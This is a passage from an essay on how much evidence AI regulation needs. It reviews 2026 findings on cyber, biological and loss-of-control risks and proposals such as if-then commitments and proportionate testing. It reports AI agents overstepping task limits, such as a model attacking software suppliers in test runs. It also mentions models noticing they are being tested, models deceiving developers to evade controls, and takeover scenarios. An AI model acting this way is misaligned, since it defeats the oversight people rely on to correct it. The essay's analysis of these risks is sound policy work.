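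British officials were more worried. In December 2025, AISI reported that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't have done, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The two findings are compatible if AI helps with some procedures and fails at others. In the trial, the models gave people usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments to use.

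Several developers added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 because they had failed to rule out a danger, not because they had found one. The safeguards therefore don't settle whether AI substantially helps amateurs make biological weapons. Nobody has shown by a demanding standard that it does, nor has anyone shown that current models are safe in this respect.

Experts and superforecasters also predicted the result of this trial. They expected 12% of people to succeed without AI and 27% with it, so they overestimated both the success rate and the effect of AI. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, but in this trial they overestimated what that improvement would let people do.

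### Loss of control

People who fear losing control of AI usually argue in three stages, and the evidence gets weaker at each one. The first is that AI agents sometimes act outside their instructions. The second is that AI will take over the work of improving AI. The third is that the resulting systems could become powerful enough to escape human control for good.

AISI's view of the first stage changed within a year. In December 2025, it reported early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only under tightly controlled conditions, and no model it tested had behaved harmfully or spontaneously, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. In 2026, it published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents in one of its own exercises, in which it ran seven models a total of 122 times.

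AISI also found that in a simulation with its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked software suppliers outside the limits of its task, without being asked to. The Next Web reported in September that this happened in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gooding points out that OpenAI had described Astra as excelling at "respecting task boundaries". Both statements could be true, since a model may behave better in ordinary use than in a hacking test, but the difference is a good reason to have testers from outside the company.

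These results would meet a demanding standard of evidence for the modest claim that capable agents sometimes pursue a goal by unauthorised means, and that one newer model did so more often than its predecessor in the same test. The model was trying to complete a hacking task and used a forbidden method. The results don't show that it had goals of its own or would have resisted being switched off.

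That explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because many people who worry about losing control of AI never supposed it would be malicious. They expected it to pursue an assigned goal by harmful means, and the tests are small examples of that. A catastrophe would require much more, because the system would have to keep going after people tried to stop it and be powerful enough to succeed. A test in which the researchers controlled the whole network can't show whether either condition would be met.

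The evidence for the second stage comes mostly from AI companies. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) states the worry most fully. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. It also cites OpenAI's report that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

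Both companies were measuring themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share of work AI does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI does a quarter of the tasks but people take as long to check them as they used to take to do them, research goes no faster.

Chan and colleagues argue that fully automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on the most advanced systems, and could compress years of progress into months or less. They call the evidence for this preliminary, and accept that limited computer hardware, tasks that are hard to automate, and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent such a speed-up. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), finds that the most extreme kind of runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic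 models suggest. He thinks these models leave out the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build.

Suppose, for example, that a new generation of AI takes twelve months to build, with nine months of research and three months of training on computers. If AI made the research ten times faster, a generation would take 3.9 months. If it made the research a hundred times faster, a generation would still take 3.1 months, because the training would still take three. Progress could then be at most four times as fast unless AI also shortened the training or made each generation a bigger improvement. Chan and colleagues could reply that millions of AI researchers would probably find ways to do both, but nobody has evidence that settles whether they would.

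The only evidence for the third stage, a permanent loss of control, is theory and expert opinion. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, said in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A well-informed person's change of mind deserves some notice, but nobody can check his judgment, and it has the same weaknesses as the forecasts of extinction. Neither his judgment nor a confident claim that people will keep control would meet any demanding standard of evidence.

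### What has changed since 2024

Direct evidence now supports several claims that critics of SB 1047 could once fairly call speculative, but the claims about the largest harms still lack such evidence.

| Claim | Best evidence in late 2026 | Would it meet a demanding standard? |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes ordinary cyberattacks faster and cheaper | Observed by a security agency | Yes, though not for the size of the effect |
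| A model can break into a well-secured network alone | Repeated government tests in simulation | Yes for the simulation, not for real companies |
| Agents sometimes act outside their instructions | Government tests in simulation | Yes |
| AI substantially helps novices make biological weapons | One randomized trial of older models | No |
| AI is taking over AI research | Figures from the developers | Not without an outside check |
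| An AI-enabled attack will kill many people | Forecast | No |
| People will permanently lose control of AI | Theory and forecast | No |

The first three claims matter to the old argument even though they are the least dramatic. Casado was right in 2024 that GPT-2 had been a false alarm, but that was a poor guide to cyberattacks two years later, because the newer models could do things GPT-2 could not.

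### Why people read the same evidence differently

Bengio and colleagues published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in February, before most of these results. They judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways. They were also uncertain whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. The Zero Energy result casts slight doubt on the judgment that current systems lacked those abilities. It doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders benefit more, since a company could use the same model to find its own weaknesses before an attacker does.

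Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to benefit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that automated tools for finding software flaws have tended to favour defenders, who can run them first. They also distinguish what a model can do from its power in the world, which depends on the access people give it and the protections around it. On this view, the tests of 2026 are mainly a reason to strengthen those protections. Haigh similarly told organisations to keep systems off the internet unless they need to be there, repair flaws within hours, and keep tested backups, and he said none of this was new.

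The weak point in this reading is that organisations have had the same advice for years. Martin recalls that in January 2026 the British government admitted it could not meet its target of protecting all government organisations from known vulnerabilities by 2030. If defenders need years to make changes that attackers now make necessary within months, it matters little that the tools favour defenders in principle. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that restricting models wouldn't repair those systems either, and that attackers with downloaded models would find the same flaws. This seems right as an argument for spending on defence. Whether it is also a reason not to restrict the most capable models as well depends on how long a restriction would delay attackers. That delay would be a few months or years, and AISI has at least begun to measure it.

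The disagreement about loss of control is over what to do with weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor still would not restrict people because of it. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence strong enough to prepare for an intelligence explosion now, because governments might have only months to respond once it began. They want auditors inside the leading companies and regular reports on how much research AI does and how fast AI is improving. They also suggest a possible limit on how fast AI's abilities grow, which Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably oppose.

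The proposed reports could test part of the disagreement. An intelligence explosion would look much less likely if AI did 80% of the research at the leading companies and progress had not sped up. But if the speed of progress doubled each time AI's share of the research rose, the idea would be hard to call speculative any longer.

### How well have people measured the benefits?

Some of the best evidence in the debate is for AI's benefits, but it mostly shows modest gains. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most.

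Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to have their mammograms read either in the usual way or with the help of AI. The doctors using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer readings to do. Finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that fewer women will die, but the trial is stronger evidence of a benefit than anyone has of a catastrophic harm from AI.

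Measurements have also contradicted some optimistic beliefs about AI. In a 2025 randomized trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The trial was small and its tools are now old, so we can't use the figure to estimate the effect of current models. The result is still a reason to be careful about relying on what users and companies say AI has done for them.

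A government needs to know which of these benefits a particular rule would take away. The Swedish doctors used a specialised program for reading X-rays, which a law on the most capable general models would probably not affect. The customer-support assistant ran on a model that is now several generations old. Delaying the next model would mean going without whatever it could do beyond existing models, and nobody can measure that before it exists. Claims that advanced AI will cure diseases or greatly speed up economic growth are forecasts, as are claims that it will cause a catastrophe.

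### What have AI rules cost?

The evidence on the effects of AI laws is thin, because the main ones are too recent for anyone to have studied them for long. The closest substitute is research on Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that took effect in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law led about a third of them to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

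This is a serious measured loss, and it supports the worry that people overlook products that never appear. But losing some of these apps may have done little harm, since a privacy law is supposed to drive out apps that misuse personal data. The result is also a better guide to broad rules than to narrow ones. Many app developers are individuals or tiny companies for whom any legal duty is expensive, while SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

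The figures usually cited for the cost of AI rules are predictions. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that the proposed AI Act would add up to about 17% to the cost of a high-risk system if its developer did none of the required work already. Opponents of the law used the study to project costs of tens of billions of euros, assuming that most developers would pay the full amount. NetChoice's claim about what SB 1047 would do to California's economy was also a prediction, and it can't be checked because Newsom vetoed the bill.

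## Can the evidence required depend on what the rule does?

A law that makes developers report accidents costs little, and a legislature can repeal it a year later. A ban on developing more capable models could cost a great deal and might be hard to undo. Requiring the same evidence for both seems odd. Many people on both sides of the argument accept some version of a *sliding bar*, where a measure needs less evidence the cheaper and more reversible it is.

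### How the bar slides

The action threshold already depends on what the rule does, because it falls when the rule's cost falls. In the earlier example, a dangerous technology would cause a $2 trillion loss, and the government could require testing or ban the technology. The table adds three measures. The figures are invented, costs are in billions of dollars, and each measure includes the milder ones above it.

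| Measure | Cost | Share of loss averted | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the measure above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Testing before release | 10 | 30% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Safeguards against misuse and theft | 40 | 40% | 5% | 15% |
| Ban on publishing the most capable models | 140 | 50% | 14% | 50% |
| Ban on developing them | 900 | 90% | 50% | 95% |

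The last column is the fairer test because a government rarely has to choose between banning development and doing nothing. Banning development is better than doing nothing when the chance of danger is above 50%. But if the government has already banned publication, banning development as well is worthwhile only when the chance is above 95%.

To justify requiring incident reports, regulators need little more than a plausible account of how harm could happen. The reports are useful even if the technology is harmless, since they help people find that out. To justify requiring tests before release, regulators need some sign that models are gaining a relevant ability, such as rising scores on simulated cyberattacks.

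A government should have evidence about a particular model before requiring safeguards on it, because safeguards can make the model less useful to honest customers. Either a worrying test result or a test that could not rule out the danger should be enough. Before banning publication, the government should have evidence that the model would let people do substantially more than they can with published models, and that keeping it private would delay attackers long enough to matter. But it can't wait for harm, because nobody can recall a published model.

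A ban on development needs strong evidence that a catastrophe is likely, or that it would be far worse than a $2 trillion loss. Its supporters should also show that milder measures would leave most of the danger in place and that developers abroad would not continue the work.

Someone who fears extinction will use a much larger loss in the calculation. If the loss were a hundred times as large, every threshold would fall to about a hundredth of its value, and a ban on development would beat doing nothing at a 0.5% chance of danger. The sliding bar ranks the measures by how much evidence they need, but it doesn't set the amount for any of them.

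Whether a rule can be repealed can matter as much as what it costs. Suppose the safeguards cost 4 a year for ten years, the danger is equally great in each of those years, and a study will show after the first year whether the danger is real. If the legislature can repeal the rule then, passing it now is better than waiting for the study when the chance that the danger is real is above 5%. If the legislature can't repeal it, passing it now is better only when that chance is above about 34%.

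### Rules about how developers work

Casper and colleagues define a *substantive rule* as one that limits what developers may do with their systems, and a *process rule* as one that limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because the documents and reports these rules require would improve that understanding.

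Under their 15 proposed objectives, governments would set up institutes to study AI risks, and developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, and let outsiders assess them too. Developers would also have to document their security, computing power and shutdown procedures, monitor how people use their systems, and report serious incidents. The public would see redacted versions of these documents. Courts could compare a company's documents with its competitors' to see whether it had been less careful.

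By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 objectives and partly adopted five as of February 2025. The United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted only one, which was to set up a government institute. None of the three had given courts the power to compare documents.

One objection is that 15 sets of duties would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies had already promised to carry out the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. That is a good answer for those companies, but not for small ones that have made no such promises.

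A size threshold can exempt small companies, and Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules because a badly drawn threshold only causes some unnecessary paperwork. But a threshold can also miss important systems. Winter and Bullock note that SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, although this gives unelected officials more power.

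Another objection is that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if policymakers were persuaded by the information the rules produced, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information about what it consumes. They are right that a company has no good claim to keep the public ignorant. But pressure for stricter rules could also come from the agency set up to read the reports, which may want more staff and more to do whatever the reports contain.

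The two kinds of rule are also harder to separate than in the food example. A duty to test is a process rule, but SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so its testing duty was the first step of a substantive rule. Labelling AI-generated content, one of the 15 objectives, changes the product itself. Comparing documents in court could cost a company far more than writing them. A legislature should therefore ask what each duty costs, whether it is called a process rule or a substantive one.

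### Rules that produce evidence

All seventeen academics who called for a high evidentiary standard in 2024 wrote a 2025 paper in *Science* with three others about how policy could produce better evidence. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), the paper's lead author, Rishi Bommasani, said the aim was to avoid being "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". The group wants companies to disclose more about how they reduce risks, and governments to encourage outside testing before release, with published results that include how much time and access the testers had. A tester who could only type questions for two days might miss a danger that another would find in two months with full access.

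They also propose a *safe harbour*, a legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. Testing whether a chatbot will help with a weapon may require breaking its terms of service, and the company could ban or sue the tester.

Such rules can be worth a lot even when the danger is unlikely. In the earlier example, a government that put the chance of danger at 1% would reject the testing rule, which costs $10 billion and averts $600 billion of loss if the danger is real. If the government could learn from reports in time whether the danger was real, it would pass the rule only when needed and gain 0.01 × $590 billion, or $5.9 billion, on average. If the reports revealed a real danger only half the time, they would still be worth about $3 billion. They would be worth nothing if the government wouldn't act on them.

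Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and, in the same month, commissioned a report on how to govern the most advanced models. In it, Bommasani and colleagues recommend disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm, which they sum up as "trust but verify". They take no position on any particular bill.

They argue that evidence can include historical comparisons, models, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system fail, as well as observed harm. They write that people can reliably predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. This is a direct answer to the industry groups that called the harms in SB 1047 theoretical because they had not happened yet.

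Their example of a missed chance is the internet. In 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the network. He lost control of it, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of them. Researchers had warned about weak security for years. But the government punished Morris without fixing the underlying flaws, which were effectively locked in once the internet became a commercial network.

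Winter and Bullock conclude from the same period that the government's hands-off approach has turned out well. Both views can be right, because better security in the original design might have had few drawbacks, while requiring a licence for every website could have prevented much of what people now value. The internet's history is a good argument for early safety measures that leave people free to experiment, but not for early restrictions on what they may build.

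The main weakness of the broader definition of evidence is that it gives a legislature no way to decide which projections to believe. The California report's best example is Exxon's climate modelling, which turned out to be accurate. But the official American estimates of ozone loss had been falling for years when scientists found the Antarctic hole, which no model had predicted. Companies can also commission simulations that favour them. Admitting simulations as evidence seems right, but somebody then has to check their assumptions, and the people best able to do that often work for the developers.

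### Promises made in advance

Even with excellent evidence, a government can argue for years about what to do. An *if-then commitment* is meant to settle that argument beforehand. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model if they aren't ready. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024) is the best-known account of the idea, which Karnofsky helped develop. The 2024 academics' blueprint has much the same structure, as Transformer pointed out. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

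His main example is a model that can advise people on making chemical or biological weapons. The *tripwire* is the ability to give someone with a college education but no relevant expertise a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that a substantial chance means more than 10%, and imagines a person with perhaps $50,000 and six months. A developer whose model had this ability could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer would also have to store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't even keep the model.

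As with the blueprint, people can agree on the promise even if they disagree about the forecast. Those who think the capability will never arrive expect the promise to require little more than some tests.

Testing is the hard part, because the ideal experiment would ask beginners to try to make a real weapon with and without the model, which nobody should do. Researchers can instead give beginners harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty or, much more cheaply, ask the model written questions. If the model does badly on easy questions, it probably can't do the harder job, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it can.

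Even a large laboratory trial may not show whether a model has crossed a tripwire. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 77 beginners with AI completed the core tasks, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 13%. Those tasks didn't amount to making a weapon, but even if they had, the trial could not have shown whether the models were above or below a 10% tripwire. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the protections are required once tests suggest that the capability is near. This reduces the chance of missing a harm but raises the chance of a false alarm.

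*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a sharper criticism by imagining a promise written in 2020 to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. Models have since done this or come close, and the post concludes that companies should pause now. Nobody made that promise, and "looks like deceptive behaviour" is too vague to be a good trigger for a pause. But the criticism identifies a real danger that people will get used to each new capability and raise the threshold for pausing.

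### What happened to Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the strictest kind of if-then commitment. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it reached the next level of capability without the required protections. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

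Anthropic (2026) said it made the change to reinforce what had worked and be more open about its decisions. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* gave another reason, saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Some of the old requirements, including a demanding level of security against theft, became recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI, the company didn't weaken any protection it already had. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

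The change has a reasonable defence. If one of five equally advanced companies pauses, it bears the whole cost and removes at most a fifth of the danger, or less if its customers move to the other four. A law that bound all five would avert far more danger for each dollar lost. Karnofsky had predicted this problem in 2024, when he wrote that voluntary promises should not be expected to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He suggested that early promises might include an escape clause for when a less careful rival was close to building something more capable.

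However, competition was predictable, and a promise made in advance is meant to bind a company when keeping it becomes difficult. Anthropic removed the most demanding part and kept the easier ones. This is some evidence that companies will keep voluntary commitments to test and report, and stronger evidence that nobody should rely on a voluntary commitment to stop. It is less relevant to if-then rules in law, because a company can't repeal a statute.

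### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend freely on preparing to regulate well later. They call this *radical optionality*. Their argument starts from four assumptions. Transformative AI might arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Because it would have military uses, it will eventually need some government oversight. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait for the technology to arrive.

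The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, because a government that could hire experts and set up secure laboratories in a month could wait for the evidence. Winter and Bullock note that private companies can pay many times what governments do, and that even Britain's AISI, with about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, gets far less than they think it should.

Their list overlaps with the 15 objectives. It includes reports to governments, public disclosure, audits, model testing and whistleblower protection. They also want better pay for government experts, shared security standards to stop foreign governments from stealing models, and definitions that an agency can update. They describe an abandoned American reporting rule as requiring about five companies to send an email every few months.

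Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to measures that would prevent regulation. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years. They opposed the proposal partly because Congress passes so few laws, only 27 in 2023, that it probably would not have reversed the ban or replaced the state laws. A ban on regulating also has serious downsides and is hard to undo, so it too needs strong evidence if the evidence required depends on what a measure does.

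Winter and Bullock use expected value to justify the spending. Even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted, they write, a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost "a thousand times over". That depends on how much it would help. Suppose transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving, and $1,000 trillion depends on how well it goes. If a programme has a 5% chance of improving the outcome by 0.01%, its expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.05 × $100 billion, or $1 billion. The programme would be well worth $10 million, but not $10 billion. The argument supports spending much more than governments do now, but not the "almost unlimited" spending they recommend.

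They discuss the objection that officials who are given new powers will find reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that the power to collect reports or test models isn't easily abused. They left broader emergency powers off the list because they take the danger of abuse seriously. In their view, the US government appeared to be punishing Anthropic over a contract dispute by misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime.

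A harder problem is that radical optionality postpones deciding how much evidence is enough. Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", but people who disagree about AI will also disagree about when that is clear. They mention if-then rules as one useful tool but don't say which capability should trigger which rule. A well-staffed agency would probably judge the evidence better than a badly staffed one, but it would still need a standard for how much evidence justifies regulating.

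### What the new laws require

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Winter and Bullock note that it also protects employees who warn about such risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish a safety protocol. The California report describes bills considered in Illinois and New York in 2025 that would have added yearly outside audits.

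The EU asks for more. Since August 2025, it has required companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate whether those models pose risks to society as a whole. Under the accompanying code of practice, the companies write a detailed safety framework and a report on each model, and send some of this material to the European AI Office.

These duties apply even if no developer has caused harm, so the laws broadly fit the idea that less burdensome rules need less evidence. Their incident-reporting rules often don't fit it, because most of the reporting triggers in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require confirmed harm, as *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model is a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The main exception in SB 53 is when a model deceives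 its developer to get around the developer's controls.

It is strange to require proof of harm here, because a developer may see a model give someone useful advice about a weapon but cannot see what that person does next. A report made after the harm is confirmed comes too late to prevent it. Gomez and colleagues compare this with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must immediately report even a single case of smallpox.

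They would require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable, and nobody can see both the risk and its consequences. Requiring high probability seems too strict, because a report is such a light burden that even a small chance of a catastrophe should be enough to justify it.

They also tested their own reporting scheme on ten cases and found that judging incidents one at a time can hide serious harm. At one point, people were using the chatbot Grok to make about 6,700 sexual deepfakes an hour without the subjects' consent. Each image might count as only a moderate harm even though millions of them together are a severe one. European financial rules already require banks to assess computer failures with the same cause together.

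Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this doesn't mean the chatbot caused them. Reporting every case would overwhelm a regulator. Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting unusual changes in the rate instead, much as banks investigate when fraud losses rise above an agreed level.

### Europe's proportionality test

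EU law has a version of the sliding bar, because any EU measure must be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain how this requirement could apply to tests of AI models. Several of them work for the European AI Office, which enforces the rules, but they write in a personal capacity.

A required test must be *suitable*, meaning it tells people something useful about the risk. It must be *necessary*, meaning no less burdensome test would be equally informative. It must also be *balanced*, meaning its burden doesn't clearly outweigh the information gained. For example, a $5 million test could be the cheapest way to learn something and still not be worth requiring.

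They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The cheapest test directs the model to the relevant code. If the model fails even with this help, it is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success proves little. The second test is more realistic but costs more to set up. The third covers many more flaws and appears to cost the most to run. A regulator could start with the cheapest test and require the others only if the result was worrying or unclear.

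Suppose a cheap test costs $10,000, a realistic one costs $1 million, and there are 100 models. Giving them all the realistic test would cost $100 million. If all of them took the cheap test first and only the 20 it didn't clear took the realistic one, the total would be $21 million.

Regulators can safely rely on the less burdensome test only if dangerous models don't pass it. Bommasani and colleagues' California report warns that models can often tell when they are being tested, so they might look less dangerous than they are. Mougan and colleagues also admit that there is no settled way to measure how much a test reveals or to weigh that against its burden. The proportionality test raises the right questions, but regulators still have to use judgment for much of the answer.

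### Where the compromise fails

Requiring less evidence for less burdensome rules works best when a government can start with a light rule, learn from it and adopt stricter ones before serious harm occurs. Harm from AI might come too fast for that. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about 18 months before it takes effect. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it would grow about fourteenfold in 18 months.

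A legislature can save time by passing an if-then rule early and letting an agency decide when the condition is met. This helps if the warning comes months before the harm, but not if the first clear sign is a fast-spreading attack. Protections against such an attack have to be in place beforehand, on weaker evidence than the sliding bar would otherwise require.

Ambiguous evidence causes a different problem. Karnofsky concedes that developers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability, so an if-then rule needs a default for unclear results. When Anthropic couldn't rule out in May 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model needed stronger safeguards, it added them, which was sensible because unnecessary safeguards would do fairly little harm. Applying the same default to a ban on development would stop the industry until somebody proved that the dangerous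 capability was absent. Ignoring every unclear result would leave people unprotected from any danger that is hard to measure. The default has to depend on how much harm each mistake would do, so even a rule written without reference to expected value relies on some estimate of it.

The compromise is least useful if only a burdensome measure would work. Reports, tests and safeguards might do little against a system that could deceive its testers and escape its safeguards. If they prevented no harm, a government would have to choose between a ban and no protection, and the original disagreement about how much evidence a ban needs would remain. The lighter measures could even make things worse by giving legislators a false sense of security, which was Newsom's worry.

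Regulators can make a costly measure cheaper by shortening it. If banning development for ten years costs $900 billion, a six-month pause might cost about $45 billion. With a 5% chance of a $2 trillion loss, the pause would be worth its cost only if it averted at least 45% of that loss. With a 20% chance, it would have to avert about 11%. Nobody knows how much safety research could achieve in six months, or whether developers abroad would pause too, so people who agree that costlier rules need stronger evidence can still disagree about a pause.
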